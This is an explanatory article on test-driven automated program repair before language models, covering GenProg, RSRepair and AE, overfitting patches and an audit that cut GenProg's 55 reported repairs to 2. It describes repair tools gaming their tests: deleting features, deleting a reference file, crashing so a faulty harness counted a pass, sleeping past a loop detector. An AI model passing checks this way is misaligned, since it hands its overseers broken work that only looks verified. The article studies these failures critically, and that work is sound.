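# Plausible but incorrect patches in automated program repair before language models

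## How test-driven repair works and what makes a patch plausible or correct

Automated program repair tools are built to fix bugs in existing programs without a programmer writing the fix. The best-known early tool is GenProg, which Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues described in 2009 in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*. GenProg makes many small changes to a faulty program, runs the program's tests on each changed version, and keeps a version that passes them all. In *Leveraging Program Equivalence for Adaptive Program Repair*, Weimer, Fry and Forrest (2013) call tools of this kind "generate-and-validate". The tools generate candidate patches, which are sets of changes to the source code, and validate them by testing.

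Other tools derive a patch from a formal specification of what the program should do, but few programs have one. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) found that 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in the Debian Linux distribution depended on the most popular library for writing such specifications. Tests are much more common, so a tool that needs only tests can work on ordinary software. The drawback of relying on tests became clear later, when researchers looked closely at the patches that GenProg and its successors had accepted. Most were wrong, and many removed the behaviour that the failing test had exercised.

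### Tests describe only part of a program

A generate-and-validate tool receives the faulty program and two groups of tests. Positive tests pass on the faulty program and encode behaviour to keep, while negative tests fail on it and expose the bug. The tool has no other information about what the program should do.

Even a ten-line C function can show the difficulty. It should return the average of `n` whole numbers, dropping any fraction, or 0 if the list is empty.

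```c
1   int mean(int *v, int n) {
2       int sum = 0;
3       int i = 0;
4       while (i < n) {
5           sum = sum + v[i];
6           i = i + 1;
7       }
8       sum = sum / n;
9       return sum;
10  }
```

The function works on every list except the empty one, where line 8 divides by zero and the program crashes on an ordinary PC. One negative test exposes the bug by calling `mean` on an empty list and checking that it returns 0.

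A correct patch inserts the check `if (n == 0) return 0;` just before line 8. Deleting line 8 also makes the test pass, but the function then no longer computes averages. With an empty list, the loop never runs, so `sum` is still 0 at line 9 and the function returns the value the test expects. A cruder patch that inserts `return 0;` at the top also passes.

| Version | Empty list | List [7] | List [4, 6] |
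|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty original | crash | 7 | 5 |
| Check inserted before line 8 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Line 8 deleted | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| `return 0;` inserted at the top | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Positive tests can rule out incorrect patches, but only if they use the right inputs. A test on the list [7] rules out the `return 0;` patch but not the deletion, because the average of a single number equals its sum. Telling the deletion from the correct patch requires a test like [4, 6], which a programmer who wrote the suite before anyone knew of the bug had no particular reason to include.

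GenProg's developers, Weimer and colleagues, saw this danger from the start. Their example was a greatest common divisor function that loops forever when its first argument is 0. The one negative test checked that the program prints 55 and stops when given 0 and 55. A version that only prints its second argument and exits passes that test. But it also prints 1029 for 1071 and 1029, where the correct answer is 21, so they added that pair as a positive test.

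No finite set of tests can fully rule out patches that pass but are incorrect. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), a retrospective on their own work, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues explain that someone can always construct a program that satisfies the written part of a partial specification but violates the unwritten part. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) point out in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that human programmers can manage with thin test suites because they know roughly what the software is supposed to do and don't want to break it. They conclude that a suite may be good enough for people but not for a repair tool.

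### GenProg, step by step

The journal paper *GenProg* (2012), by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the original algorithm. Its experiments used one negative test and typically two to six positive tests per program.

GenProg first decides where to make changes. It parses the source code into a tree of statements (assignments, function calls, conditionals, loops), adds code that logs each statement as it runs, and runs the tests. A statement that only the negative test executes gets a weight of 1.0. If a positive test also executes it, the weight drops to 0.01 or 0, depending on the setting. All other statements get 0, and GenProg never alters them, though it may copy them. The idea is that code that runs only when the program misbehaves is likely to contain the bug and fairly safe to change.

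This works well for the paper's main example, a web server that crashes on a request with a negative content length, because only the failing test reaches the few lines that handle such requests. It works badly for `mean`, because lines 2, 3, 4 and 8 run for the empty list and for every other list too. With the weight for shared statements at 0, GenProg could change nothing in the function. In a later overview, *Current Challenges in Automatic Software Repair* (2013), Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer reported that on their largest set of bugs, weighting the statements equally worked better, as did favouring the shared ones. They considered the matter unresolved.

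For each statement that it mutates, GenProg picks one of three operations with equal probability: delete the statement, insert another statement after it, or swap it with another statement. (Later versions replace the statement instead of swapping.) GenProg picks the other statement at random from anywhere in the same program. It writes no new code and does not edit inside expressions, so it cannot turn a `<` into a `<=`. It assumes that a program which lacks a check in one place has that check somewhere else. *Do the Fix Ingredients Already Exist?* (Martinez, Weimer and Monperrus, 2014) singles this out as a critical assumption of the technique. The assumption holds for the web server, because another function already rejects content lengths of zero or less and GenProg can copy that check.

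These rules make GenProg much more likely to try a deletion than any particular insertion. Suppose `mean` is in a program of 5,000 statements, only one of which is `if (n == 0) return 0;`. Once GenProg picks line 8 for mutation, it deletes the line with probability 1/3. Once it picks the loop above, it inserts the right check after it with probability 1/3 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 15,000. If the program has no such check anywhere, the insertion is outside GenProg's search space (the set of patches it can generate), while the deletion is always in it.

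GenProg then compiles each variant, runs the tests and computes a score, the fitness:

fitness = W_pos × (number of positive tests passed) + W_neg × (number of negative tests passed)

The 2012 experiments gave a variant 1 point for each positive test it passed (W_pos) and 10 for each negative test (W_neg). A variant that does not compile scores 0. If `mean` has the empty list as its negative test and [7] as its only positive test, the faulty original scores 1, while the correct patch and the deletion both reach the maximum of 11. GenProg returns whichever it finds first. If [4, 6] is added as a positive test, the correct patch scores 12 and the deletion still scores 11, so the search continues past the deletion.

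Because GenProg weights the negative test heavily, a stub that does nothing can score higher than the faulty original program. With two to six positive tests, the original scores between 2 and 6, while the stub scores 10 by passing only the negative test. GenProg would not return the stub as a repair, but it would rank it above the original as a parent for the next round.

Those rounds are the "genetic" part of GenProg, which keeps a population of 40 variants. In each generation it discards variants with a score of 0 and selects 20 parents, favouring high scores. It then pairs the parents and crosses each pair by swapping everything after a random cut point in the list of weighted statements, which gives two offspring per pair. It mutates the parents and offspring to form the next population. A run ends when a variant passes every test, or after 10 generations. A trial consisted of at most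 two runs, one for each setting of the weights, so it could cover roughly 800 variants. Later versions store each variant as a short list of edits instead of a whole program, and score it on all the negative tests plus a random sample of the positive ones. They run the full suite only on variants with a perfect score.

The winning variant usually contains at least ten times as many changes as it needs. GenProg removes the extra ones by delta debugging, which systematically drops subsets of the changes and reruns the tests. It stops when removing any single remaining change would make a test fail. In the 2012 experiments, the resulting patches averaged about five lines, short enough for a programmer to read easily. However, GenProg uses only the same test suite to decide which changes to drop. Suppose the winning variant of `mean` both inserts the check and deletes line 8, and [7] is the only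 positive test. Either change alone can be removed without making a test fail. Delta debugging will remove one of them, and it may remove the correct one because the program passes the tests with either.

### Random search and enumeration

Evolutionary search helps if partial progress toward a repair raises a patch's score. In the benchmark of 105 bugs that GenProg's developers assembled for later experiments, most bugs have a single negative test, so a full repair passes only one more test than the unpatched program. Qi, Long and colleagues point out that this score gives the search no intermediate improvements to follow, and that genetic search can then easily turn into random search.

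A separate group had already tried random search on purpose. Qi, Mao and Lei (2013) presented their tool as TrpAutoRepair in *Efficient Automated Program Repair through Fault-Recorded Testing Prioritization*, and Qi, Mao and colleagues published it again in 2014 as RSRepair. It copies and deletes statements as GenProg does, but it drops populations, crossover and fitness and tries random single edits one at a time. It uses the tests that rejected earlier candidates in the same run to decide which tests are most informative, runs those first, and abandons a candidate at the first failure. On 23 of 24 real bugs, RSRepair needed fewer candidates and fewer test runs than GenProg.

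AE, introduced by Weimer and colleagues in 2013, also removes the randomness. It goes through single edits in a fixed order, starting with the most suspicious statements. It uses GenProg's deletions and insertions but leaves out replacements by default, because it counts each one as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. Before testing a candidate, AE checks whether it must behave identically to one it has already tried. For instance, two insertions of the same text at the same place are equivalent, and an assignment to a variable that the program never reads again changes nothing. On the bugs that both AE and GenProg could repair, these checks cut the number of single edits to consider by 88 percent. AE also starts with the test that has failed most often so far and drops a candidate as soon as any test fails.

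Over those same bugs, AE needed the equivalent of 186 runs of the test suite, against 3,252 for GenProg. This reduction matters because passing candidates are rare. When Weimer and colleagues tried every single edit in GenProg's space for one bug in the compression program gzip, 46 of 75,905 passed. AE and RSRepair find a passing patch with less testing, but like GenProg, they accept the first candidate that passes every test, so either would accept the deletion of line 8 in `mean`.

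### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

In 2012, Le Goues and colleagues defined a repair as a set of changes that makes the program pass its tests, and noted that all such patches are "acceptable" by this definition. Qi, Long and colleagues later distinguished plausible patches from correct ones. A patch is plausible if the patched program gives the right result on every test that the tool used to validate it. It is correct if it removes the defect and keeps all the behaviour people want from the program, including behaviour that no test covers.

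A plausible but incorrect patch is called an overfitting patch. The term comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it does well on its training data and badly on new data. Smith and colleagues gave the repair tool one test suite as training data and kept a second, independent suite hidden from it. They said that a patch overfits if it passes the first suite and fails part of the second. If the training tests are the empty list and [7], the deletion in `mean` overfits because it passes both but would fail a hidden test on [4, 6].

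Weimer and colleagues wrote down the ideal as a formula, which has two conditions on tests that nobody has run yet. If *P* is the faulty program and *m* the patched one, then for every future test *t*:

- if *t* is a test of ordinary behaviour and *P* passes *t*, then *m* passes *t*;
- if *t* is another instance of the same bug, then *m* passes *t*.

The deletion in `mean` breaks the first condition. A patch can also break the second, for example by handling only the one malicious input in the negative test. The researchers who proposed the formula knew that a low-quality patch can appear to succeed when the available tests are inadequate.

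A repair tool returns only patches that pass the test suite, so the suite cannot distinguish a correct patch from one that wrongly deletes code but still passes. Rerunning the same tests does not help, so correctness has to be judged by some means outside the suite.

Researchers have checked whether patches are correct in several ways, all imperfect. Held-out tests are objective and easy to rerun, but they also describe the intended behaviour only partially, so they can prove a patch wrong but not right. Comparing a patch with the developer patch, the fix made by the project's own programmers, catches more incorrect patches. It can also reject correct ones, since there are usually many ways to fix a bug, and Le Goues and colleagues argued in 2025 that this comparison, now customary, is probably too strict. Reading a patch and reasoning about it can identify a correct fix that differs from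 the developers', but the result depends on the reader's judgement.

Qi, Long and colleagues read each plausible patch in context and, for each one they considered wrong, produced an input on which it misbehaves. They then checked that the developers' version gives the right output on that input. Readers can rerun these inputs themselves instead of trusting someone else's reading of the code. The researchers concede that correctness can be hard to determine in general, and sometimes has no clear definition, but maintain that it was clear for the bugs they studied.

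### Three ways to decide that a test has passed

So far, "passing a test" has meant producing the right answer, but real test suites often require less. The test oracle is the rule that decides whether a program's behaviour on an input counts as a pass. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys the many forms an oracle can take, three of which matter for repair.

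The strongest check compares the program's output with an answer known to be correct. For the list [4, 6], the correct answer is 5, so the check rejects the version of `mean` without line 8, which returns 10. Somebody has to supply the correct answer, though, and for a program that decodes images or compiles code, that answer may be large and tedious to produce.

A weaker oracle checks only the exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends, with 0 meaning success by convention. Qi, Long and colleagues found that 73 of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, an image file library, checked whether the libtiff tools returned 0 but didn't check the images. A patched tool could write a corrupted image, exit with 0 and pass. The researchers call such a check a weak proxy because it tests for something easier to achieve than correct output.

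GenProg's test harness ran the tests for the PHP language through a script written in PHP, and it executed that script with the patched copy of PHP. A patch could therefore break the script that checked it. The harness also discarded the part of the exit status that records a crash, so if a memory fault crashed the script, the harness counted a pass.

The third oracle checks only whether the program crashed. Barr and colleagues class this as an implicit oracle, which detects "obvious" faults. It requires no knowledge of what the program is for, so it is the natural choice for fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs whose correct outputs nobody has worked out. A sanitizer helps this oracle detect more errors by adding checks that stop the program at an error such as reading past the end of an array, even if the program would otherwise have kept running.

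Barr and colleagues judge real oracles against a perfect one that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The crash oracle is nearly complete, because correct programs seldom crash, but it is far from sound. If a small program prints the result of `mean` and then exits normally, all three patched versions in the table pass both the exit-code check and the crash check on every list shown, including the version that returns 0 for everything. A patch that makes the program quit immediately with error code 1 fails the exit-code check but passes the crash check.

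The choice of oracle also determines whether an accepted patch is plausible. A patch is plausible only if it produces the right results on the validation tests. If the harness checks a weaker condition, the tool can accept a patch that gives wrong answers on inputs in the test suite.

GenProg's developers used both strong and weak oracles in their negative tests. In the simplified version of the web server example, the test sends the malicious request and checks whether the server is still running. Le Goues and colleagues show that a server whose request handler does nothing passes this test. In the actual experiment, they followed the attack with a legitimate request for the home page and required the correct page in return, so a server that had stopped serving pages would fail. For another web server, lighttpd, the negative test passed as long as the attack did not retrieve the contents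 of a password file, so any change that prevented a reply would have passed.

With a crash oracle, the negative test for `mean` checks only that the function returns on an empty list, not that it returns 0, so a patch that returns 99 passes. Only positive tests that run the patched lines can then check whether the function is otherwise correct.

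## What GenProg's developers reported about their own patches

GenProg's developers reported patches that removed features, starting with their first paper. They chose most of the cases themselves, so their reports cannot show how often GenProg produces such patches. But they knew exactly which tests each run had used, so it is often possible to trace a bad patch to a missing test.

### A web server with and without a POST test

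The clearest case is nullhttpd, the web server that crashes on a negative content length. Browsers use GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to submit data such as a completed form, and the bug is in the code for POST. Weimer and colleagues gave GenProg six positive tests. Five sent GET requests for two ordinary pages, a missing page, an image and a directory. The sixth sent a POST request to a script that echoes what it receives. They then ran GenProg again without the POST test.

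A server that refuses only POST requests still passes the negative test, because the home page request that follows the attack is a GET request. With GenProg's usual weights of 1 and 10, the scores are:

| Version of nullhttpd | With five GET tests | With the POST test added |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty original | 5 | 6 |
| POST removed | 15 | 15 |
| POST kept, length checked | 15 | 16 |

When the test suite contained only GET tests, GenProg returned a patch that removed POST support, and the patched server answered every POST request with an error page. The patch earned the full 15 points, so the search stopped. With the POST test added, the same patch scores 15 out of 16 and the search continues.

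The missing test also affected which statements GenProg was likely to change. Without a POST test, only the negative test ran the POST code, so every statement in it had the full weight. Le Goues and colleagues call deleting those statements "the most expedient way" to pass. Once a positive test also runs the POST code, the statements that both tests run lose nearly all their weight. Adding one test therefore kept the bad patch from getting a perfect score and made GenProg less likely to try it.

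With all six tests, GenProg found a five-line patch that sends POST data through a different function that already checks the length. The project's programmers instead added a check to the faulty function. GenProg's developers judged that their patch fixed the vulnerability and kept the wanted behaviour.

Two other programs in the 2009 paper lost features that no test covered. Atris, a Tetris game, had two positive tests. Its patch removed the code that builds the path to a user's preferences file, so every user got the default settings. Indent, which formats source code, had five positive tests, all random inputs that had not triggered the bug. Its patch removed the handling of ordinary C comments. Weimer and colleagues concluded that their technique "aggressively prunes functionality" unless tests cover it. They presented this as a tradeoff between speed and quality. GenProg patched atris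 in under 100 seconds with two tests, while the full nullhttpd repair took ten minutes with six.

### Four more security repairs

The 2012 journal paper describes four other security repairs in detail. In each, one exploit served as the negative test and a few ordinary uses of the program as positive tests.

The PHP bug was in string replacement. The exploit was a request to replace each of 65,538 As with a string of 65,535 Bs. The result would be more than four billion characters long, so the calculation of its length overflowed. The developers wrote three positive tests by hand, covering loops, splitting and joining strings, and some popular built-in functions. GenProg's patch disabled all replacement of single characters, so PHP returned the original text unchanged. Replacing longer strings still worked because a different function handles it.

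The negative test for PHP required correct output as well as no crash, but the patched PHP passed it without making the replacement, so the expected output cannot have included the replaced text. None of the three positive tests can have depended on replacing a single character either.

In openldap, a directory server, a malformed request could trigger a crash in a loop that reads long tags, the numeric labels on parts of a message. The positive tests were the first 25 seconds of the project's regression suite, and the negative test was a copy of one of them with the malformed request inserted in the middle. GenProg deleted the whole loop, which limits the server to 127 different tags. Le Goues and colleagues defended the patch because openldap defines only about 30. In 2025, Le Goues and colleagues compared it with the developer patch, which kept the loop and removed unnecessary assertions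 (checks that stop the program when they fail), and argued that the two versions behave identically in practice. That seems right, but the tests did not establish it. The argument depends on the small number of tags in the protocol, which the researchers knew about and GenProg did not use.

The patch for the web server lighttpd is harder to defend. The positive tests requested static pages and ran a script that prints the server's settings. The negative test checked only that the attack did not retrieve the password file. GenProg's patch left a variable in a size calculation without an initial value, so that a loop stops early when it handles very long data. The contents of such a variable depend on the machine. Le Goues and colleagues acknowledged that the patch might reduce functionality on very long messages, though they did not see this in their experiments.

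The last of the four was wu-ftpd, a file transfer server that passed a user's command to a printing function as if it were a formatting template. An attacker could use this to take control of the machine. GenProg changed the call to print an empty string, which removed one piece of the server's logging output. One of the five positive tests was a harmless use of the vulnerable command, SITE EXEC, so a patch that disabled the command would have failed that test. The PHP tests included no similar check for single-character replacement.

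Of the final patches for the paper's 16 programs, seven insert code, seven delete code and two do both. Le Goues and colleagues point out that a deletion need not do harm, since the deleted code may itself be the error. They say this of the deletions in uniq, deroff and flex. Each of the other four, in PHP, atris, openldap and lighttpd, removes or may remove some behaviour.

The count can also understate lost functionality, because an inserted early return can disable a feature without deleting a line. The 2012 paper lists the indent patch among the insertions, although the 2009 patch for the same infinite loop removed comment handling. These may be different patches, since GenProg's random search can find several for one bug. GenProg's developers inspected all 16 patches themselves and judged them acceptable, but said a comprehensive code review was beyond the paper's scope.

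### Fuzzing, exploit variants and replayed traffic

Le Goues and colleagues also tested three of the patches, those for nullhttpd, lighttpd and PHP, with inputs that GenProg had not used. It was important to know what a patch might break because they envisioned using GenProg to repair servers automatically. An intrusion detector would flag a suspicious request, the server would pause, and GenProg would write a patch that could go live at once. GenProg would build the negative test from the flagged request, and a variant would pass if it finished handling the request without setting off the detector, so nobody would have to supply a correct answer. The experiments themselves used the hand-made tests described above.

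To look for new faults, the researchers sent each server 100,000 randomly generated web requests before and after the repair, a number taken from a Microsoft rule for security-critical changes. No program failed any additional requests, and lighttpd failed the same 1,410 both times. This is decent evidence that the patches did not add crashes in the code that handles requests, but much weaker evidence that the servers still worked properly. A crash is often the only clear sign of failure on a generated input, as Le Goues and colleagues noted in their 2013 overview. The patched PHP failed no new requests even though the researchers already knew that it could no longer replace single characters.

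They also generated ten variants of each exploit, to check that the patches did more than reject one particular input. The original lighttpd was vulnerable to nine of its ten variants, and the patched version resisted all ten. The other patches also defeated the variant attacks. This test helps show whether a patch handles every instance of the bug, the second half of the ideal described earlier, but it cannot detect a patch that blocks too much. For example, a version of nullhttpd that refused all POST requests would resist every variant of a POST attack.

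Only one of the three experiments, which replayed recorded traffic, could detect lost features. For the two web servers, the researchers replayed 138,226 requests that the University of Virginia's computer science department had received over 14 hours in November 2008. For PHP, they ran the department's room reservation system, which had 16,417 lines of PHP, and replayed 12,375 requests from one day. A request counted as successful only if the client got exactly the right data before it sent its next request.

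The nullhttpd and lighttpd patches had no noticeable effect on the number of successful requests. More surprisingly, the PHP patch had hardly any effect either. In 2025 the developers reported that the share of PHP requests whose results differed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero.

Le Goues and colleagues looked into why the loss did so little damage, given that the reservation system called the string replacement function in 28 places. Eleven of the calls still worked because they replaced longer strings. Many of the others were in code that rarely ran. Some had nothing to replace, such as a call to turn underscores into spaces in labels that contained no underscores.

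A few of the calls, however, cleaned up text before it went into a database query, to prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. The patch disabled that defence, but the system remained safe because it also used a separate function for the same purpose. An application that relied only on single-character replacement could have become vulnerable to injection through a patch meant to close a security hole. Replaying ordinary traffic would be unlikely to reveal this, since ordinary users do not send injection attacks. The experiment also measured only how much one application needed the missing feature on one day, and other PHP applications may use it constantly.

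The researchers also tested what GenProg would do after a false alarm, when there was no bug to fix. They picked three legitimate requests that the intrusion detector had rated closest to suspicious, and told GenProg to "repair" nullhttpd so that it no longer gave its normal response to them.

GenProg found patches for two of the three requests. One request was malformed, and the patched server answered it with a success header and an error page. The other asked only for information about a page, and the patch removed an instruction telling browsers not to store the response. Neither change had a significant effect on the replayed traffic. GenProg found no patch for the third request because it was almost identical to the positive test for the home page. GenProg again changed correct behaviour only where no positive test covered it.

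### What Weimer told other researchers in 2013

Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, gave a blunter account in an August 2013 conference keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. Several of his examples involved tests that did not check what their writers thought they checked.

One incorrect patch came from a trial of GenProg at MIT Lincoln Labs on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the output was in sorted order. GenProg returned a version that always output nothing, which passed because an empty list is in sorted order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same items as the input. As with nullhttpd, Weimer reported that more tests gave a better repair.

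In another experiment, which repaired compiled programs rather than source code, each test compared the program's output file with a trusted reference file. GenProg produced a program that deleted the reference file and output nothing. The comparison was a strong oracle in principle, but it assumed that the program under test could not alter the reference. The PHP test harness had a similar weakness because it counted crashes as passes, and Weimer reported that GenProg passed its tests by producing a version of PHP that crashed every time.

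Other variants caused trouble outside the tests. Some slept forever, which got past a check that detected infinite loops by measuring processor use. Some killed the command shell that had started them. Others sent the developers so much email that Amazon, whose computers they were renting, warned them about spam. The projects' own tests were sometimes poor. One passed only if the current date was before December 31, 2012. Another generated a random identifier beginning with 999 and, because of a typo, checked that it began with 9996. GenProg's developers added a sanity check before each repair to confirm that the original program compiled, passed every positive test and failed every negative one. This caught many problems with setting up the bugs, but it could not show whether the tests were demanding enough.

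These stories show what can happen, but not how often. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) retells the sorting and deleted-file cases. It is a collection of first-hand accounts, and its authors include Weimer and his fellow GenProg developer Stephanie Forrest. The organisers picked its 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits", so striking failures are bound to be overrepresented.

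Weimer advised asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass each test. He gave two examples of problematic tests. One passes any program that finishes within ten seconds, and the other passes any program whose output lacks a particular bad string. A program that does nothing passes both. The negative test for lighttpd was of the second type.

The three questions quickly identify tests that require almost nothing, but they don't reveal behavior that a set of good tests leaves uncovered. The negative test for nullhttpd does well on all three because a server that is empty, loops forever or crashes cannot return the home page. GenProg still removed POST support when no other test used it.

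Weimer summed up the problem as "repair quality = min(technique, test suite)". By this formula, improving the search does not help once the tests are the weaker part. Taken literally, that is a little too pessimistic. With only the GET tests, the nullhttpd patch that checks the length and the one that removes POST both score 15. A tool that happened to try the length check first would return a good repair, but the tests give GenProg no basis for choosing it over the other.

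### The claim of 55 repairs out of 105

GenProg's best-known result came from a much larger experiment. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in widely used C programs. At computer rental prices, the experiment cost $403, or $7.32 per repaired bug, and a successful run took 96 minutes on average.

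The researchers wanted to avoid choosing bugs that suited their tool. They looked for projects with at least 50,000 lines of C, 10 usable tests and 300 saved versions, then searched each project's history for points where a change by its programmers made a failing test pass. They used the tests that began to pass as negative tests and those that passed both before and after the change as positive tests. They took these from each project's most recent test suite, which included tests written after the bug. They kept every bug that met their conditions, up to 45 per program. Every bug had therefore mattered enough for someone to fix it, and had a developer patch for comparison. Le Goues calls the benchmark ManyBugs in her 2013 dissertation, *Automatic Program Repair Using Genetic Programming*.

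For each bug, GenProg ran ten searches in parallel and stopped when one found a patch that passed every test. Each search had a limit of 10 generations or 12 hours.

| Program | Lines of code | Tests | Bugs | Reported repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fbc (Basic compiler) | 97,000 | 773 | 3 | 1 |
| gmp (precision arithmetic) | 145,000 | 146 | 2 | 1 |
| gzip (compression) | 491,000 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
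| libtiff (image files) | 77,000 | 78 | 24 | 17 |
| lighttpd (web server) | 62,000 | 295 | 9 | 5 |
| PHP (language) | 1,046,000 | 8,471 | 44 | 28 |
| Python (language) | 407,000 | 355 | 11 | 1 |
| wireshark (network analysis) | 2,814,000 | 63 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 5,139,000 | 10,193 | 105 | 55 |

The totals combine very different programs. PHP accounts for 83 percent of the tests, while gzip has 12 tests for nearly half a million lines of code. PHP and libtiff also account for 45 of the 55 successes. GenProg found passing patches for 66 percent of their bugs, against 27 percent (10 of 37) in the other six programs. These are also the two programs with the weak oracles described earlier: most libtiff tests checked only the exit code, and the PHP harness could count a crash as a pass. The programs differ in other ways, so this comparison does not prove that weak checks produced the successes,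 but it is a good reason to look at the patches before accepting the total.

When the researchers let all ten searches run to the end, GenProg produced 318 distinct patches for the 55 bugs. They said they had not inspected all of these by hand, and they compared two repairs in detail with the versions written by the programs' own developers.

One patch was for a Python bug in which the year "70" could mean either 70 or 1970. The project's programmers fixed it by removing 17 lines of special handling, along with a table and a setting they used. GenProg removed the same 17 lines but left the unused table and setting in place. The example is useful because deleting code was the right fix. The other patch was for a PHP bug that released memory still in use. The programmers' patch prevented the wrong release, while GenProg's let it happen and then undid it. The researchers judged both GenProg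 patches to have the same logical effect as the human ones.

From this they suggested that GenProg's repairs are "often functionally equivalent" to human patches. Two detailed comparisons, which they chose as indicative, cannot show how often the repairs are equivalent. Their statistics do not settle that question either. They found no significant link between a bug's severity and GenProg's success, which is some evidence that it did not succeed only on trivial bugs, but only 28 of the 105 bugs had a severity rating.

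For 33 of the bugs, the human fix included something that GenProg cannot do, such as adding a new global variable, but GenProg still found passing patches for 11 of them. The researchers explained that GenProg can often reuse an existing variable to the same effect. Another possible explanation is that the tests never checked the missing part of the fix.

Because some of the oracles were weak, 55 is at most a count of plausible patches. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) notes that a later audit by Qi and colleagues put the number of correctly repaired bugs at 2. Le Goues and colleagues had defined "repaired" explicitly and written that developers must inspect and validate GenProg's patches. But the paper's abstract used the word "repaired", and its subtitle was "Fixing 55 out of 105 Bugs for $8 Each". Someone who read only those would have had no reason to suspect that the researchers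 had left most of the patches unexamined.

### When deleting a feature may be acceptable

GenProg's developers defended some patches that deleted functionality. In 2009 they called the nullhttpd patch that disabled POST "not unreasonable" as a quick fix, and said it was safer than the common practice of running a server in read-only mode after an alarm. They made the same case for PHP in 2012, arguing that administrators often switch a system into a restricted mode to stop an attack. Le Goues and colleagues cited an average of 28 days for human repairs to security-critical bugs, and nine days passed between the publication of the wu-ftpd exploit and the release of a patch. A site under attack in the meantime may have to choose between losing one feature and shutting down the server.

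In their 2013 overview, GenProg's developers added an anecdotal observation that, when tests are inadequate, GenProg seems more likely to remove functionality than to introduce a new exploitable weakness. But removing functionality can itself introduce such a weakness, as in the case of the string replacement calls that cleaned up database queries.

By 2025 their position was more qualified. They wrote that deleting code may be acceptable in some cases, such as when a vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available. Many bugs are in code that seldom runs, and removing that code may sometimes improve security with little effect on users. They added that this depends on context, which makes it hard to evaluate in large experiments.

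The argument is reasonable for an emergency, but only if someone knows what the patch has removed. An administrator who turns on read-only mode knows which features are gone and can turn them back on later. GenProg does not report what its patches disable, and in the automatic system its developers proposed, a patch could be deployed before anyone read it. The patches are short, so a programmer who knew the code could often work out what they disabled, as the developers did for PHP.

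The emergency argument also gives little support to the figure of 55 out of 105. The researchers chose those bugs because a failing test later passed, whether or not anyone was attacking the software. Some were security holes, including a PHP memory bug with a public vulnerability number. But nobody needs an emergency patch that disables dates to fix a bug like Python's handling of the year "70". A repair for that bug is useful only if it handles dates correctly.

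## Published patches re-examined by hand

By 2015, developers of three generate-and-validate repair systems had reported strong results: 55 of 105 bugs repaired for GenProg, 54 of the same 105 for AE, and all 24 bugs in a subset of GenProg's 55 for RSRepair. Several papers had analysed these patches or built on them, but Qi and colleagues at MIT could find no systematic check of whether the patches were correct, and released their own in May 2015.

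They could do this because the tools' developers had put their patches online, and GenProg's developers had also released their tests and test scripts. The MIT group wanted to include PAR, another prominent repair tool, but never obtained its patches despite repeated requests.

### The steps of the audit

Qi and colleagues first repeated a check that the tools should already have done. They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the test suite's inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. A patch that gave a wrong output was not even plausible.

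They then judged each plausible patch by reading it and wrote a new test to expose each wrong one. The patches they judged correct all behaved the same way as the developers' fixes, and the ones they judged wrong all behaved differently.

Finally, they examined the effect of each plausible patch, however complicated the patch looked. They counted a patch as a functionality deletion if it had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or as inserting one `return` or `exit`.

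The samples differ between tools. GenProg's patches came from ten runs per bug. RSRepair's developers had run it 100 times per bug, and the MIT group took the first five patches for each. AE's developers had reported one patch per repaired bug.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
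| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bugs reported repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Bugs correctly repaired | 2 | 2 | 3 |

GenProg's total fell from 55 bugs to 18 because the software that ran the tests accepted patches that failed them. It then fell to 2 because the tests, even when run properly, left too much of each program unchecked.

The three columns are not independent evidence. RSRepair and AE both build on GenProg and use its test infrastructure, and their developers evaluated them on the same bugs. All three tools correctly repaired the same two bugs, and AE repaired one more, so the seven successes in the last row involve only three bugs.

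### Checks that accepted failing patches

The fall from 55 to 18 happened entirely in PHP and libtiff, the two programs that supplied most of GenProg's reported successes.

| Program | Bugs reported repaired | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs correctly repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 28 | 5 | 1 |
| libtiff | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Other six programs | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Only 29 of GenProg's 196 PHP patches were plausible, and only 18 of its 155 libtiff patches. In the other six programs, all 63 patches passed when the MIT group ran them again. (In one place the audit gives 138 implausible PHP patches out of 167. That must be a slip, because 167 PHP patches and 137 libtiff patches are needed to make up the total of 304 implausible ones.)

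The PHP fault was in GenProg's harness, which ran PHP's own test script with the patched copy of PHP and ignored part of the exit status. Two lines of C decided whether to accept a patch. In essence they were:

```c
int res = system(buffer) >> 8;
if (res == 0) { /* accept patch */ }
```

Here `buffer` holds the command that starts the script. The `system` function runs the command and returns a status number. The upper eight bits hold the exit code, and the lower eight record whether something killed the command before it finished. The `>> 8` discards the lower eight bits.

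If the script finishes and reports a failed test with exit code 1, the status is 256, which becomes 1 after the shift, and the harness rejects the patch. But if the patch has broken PHP so badly that the script crashes with a memory fault (signal 11 on Unix systems), the status is 11, which becomes 0 after the shift, and the harness accepts the patch.

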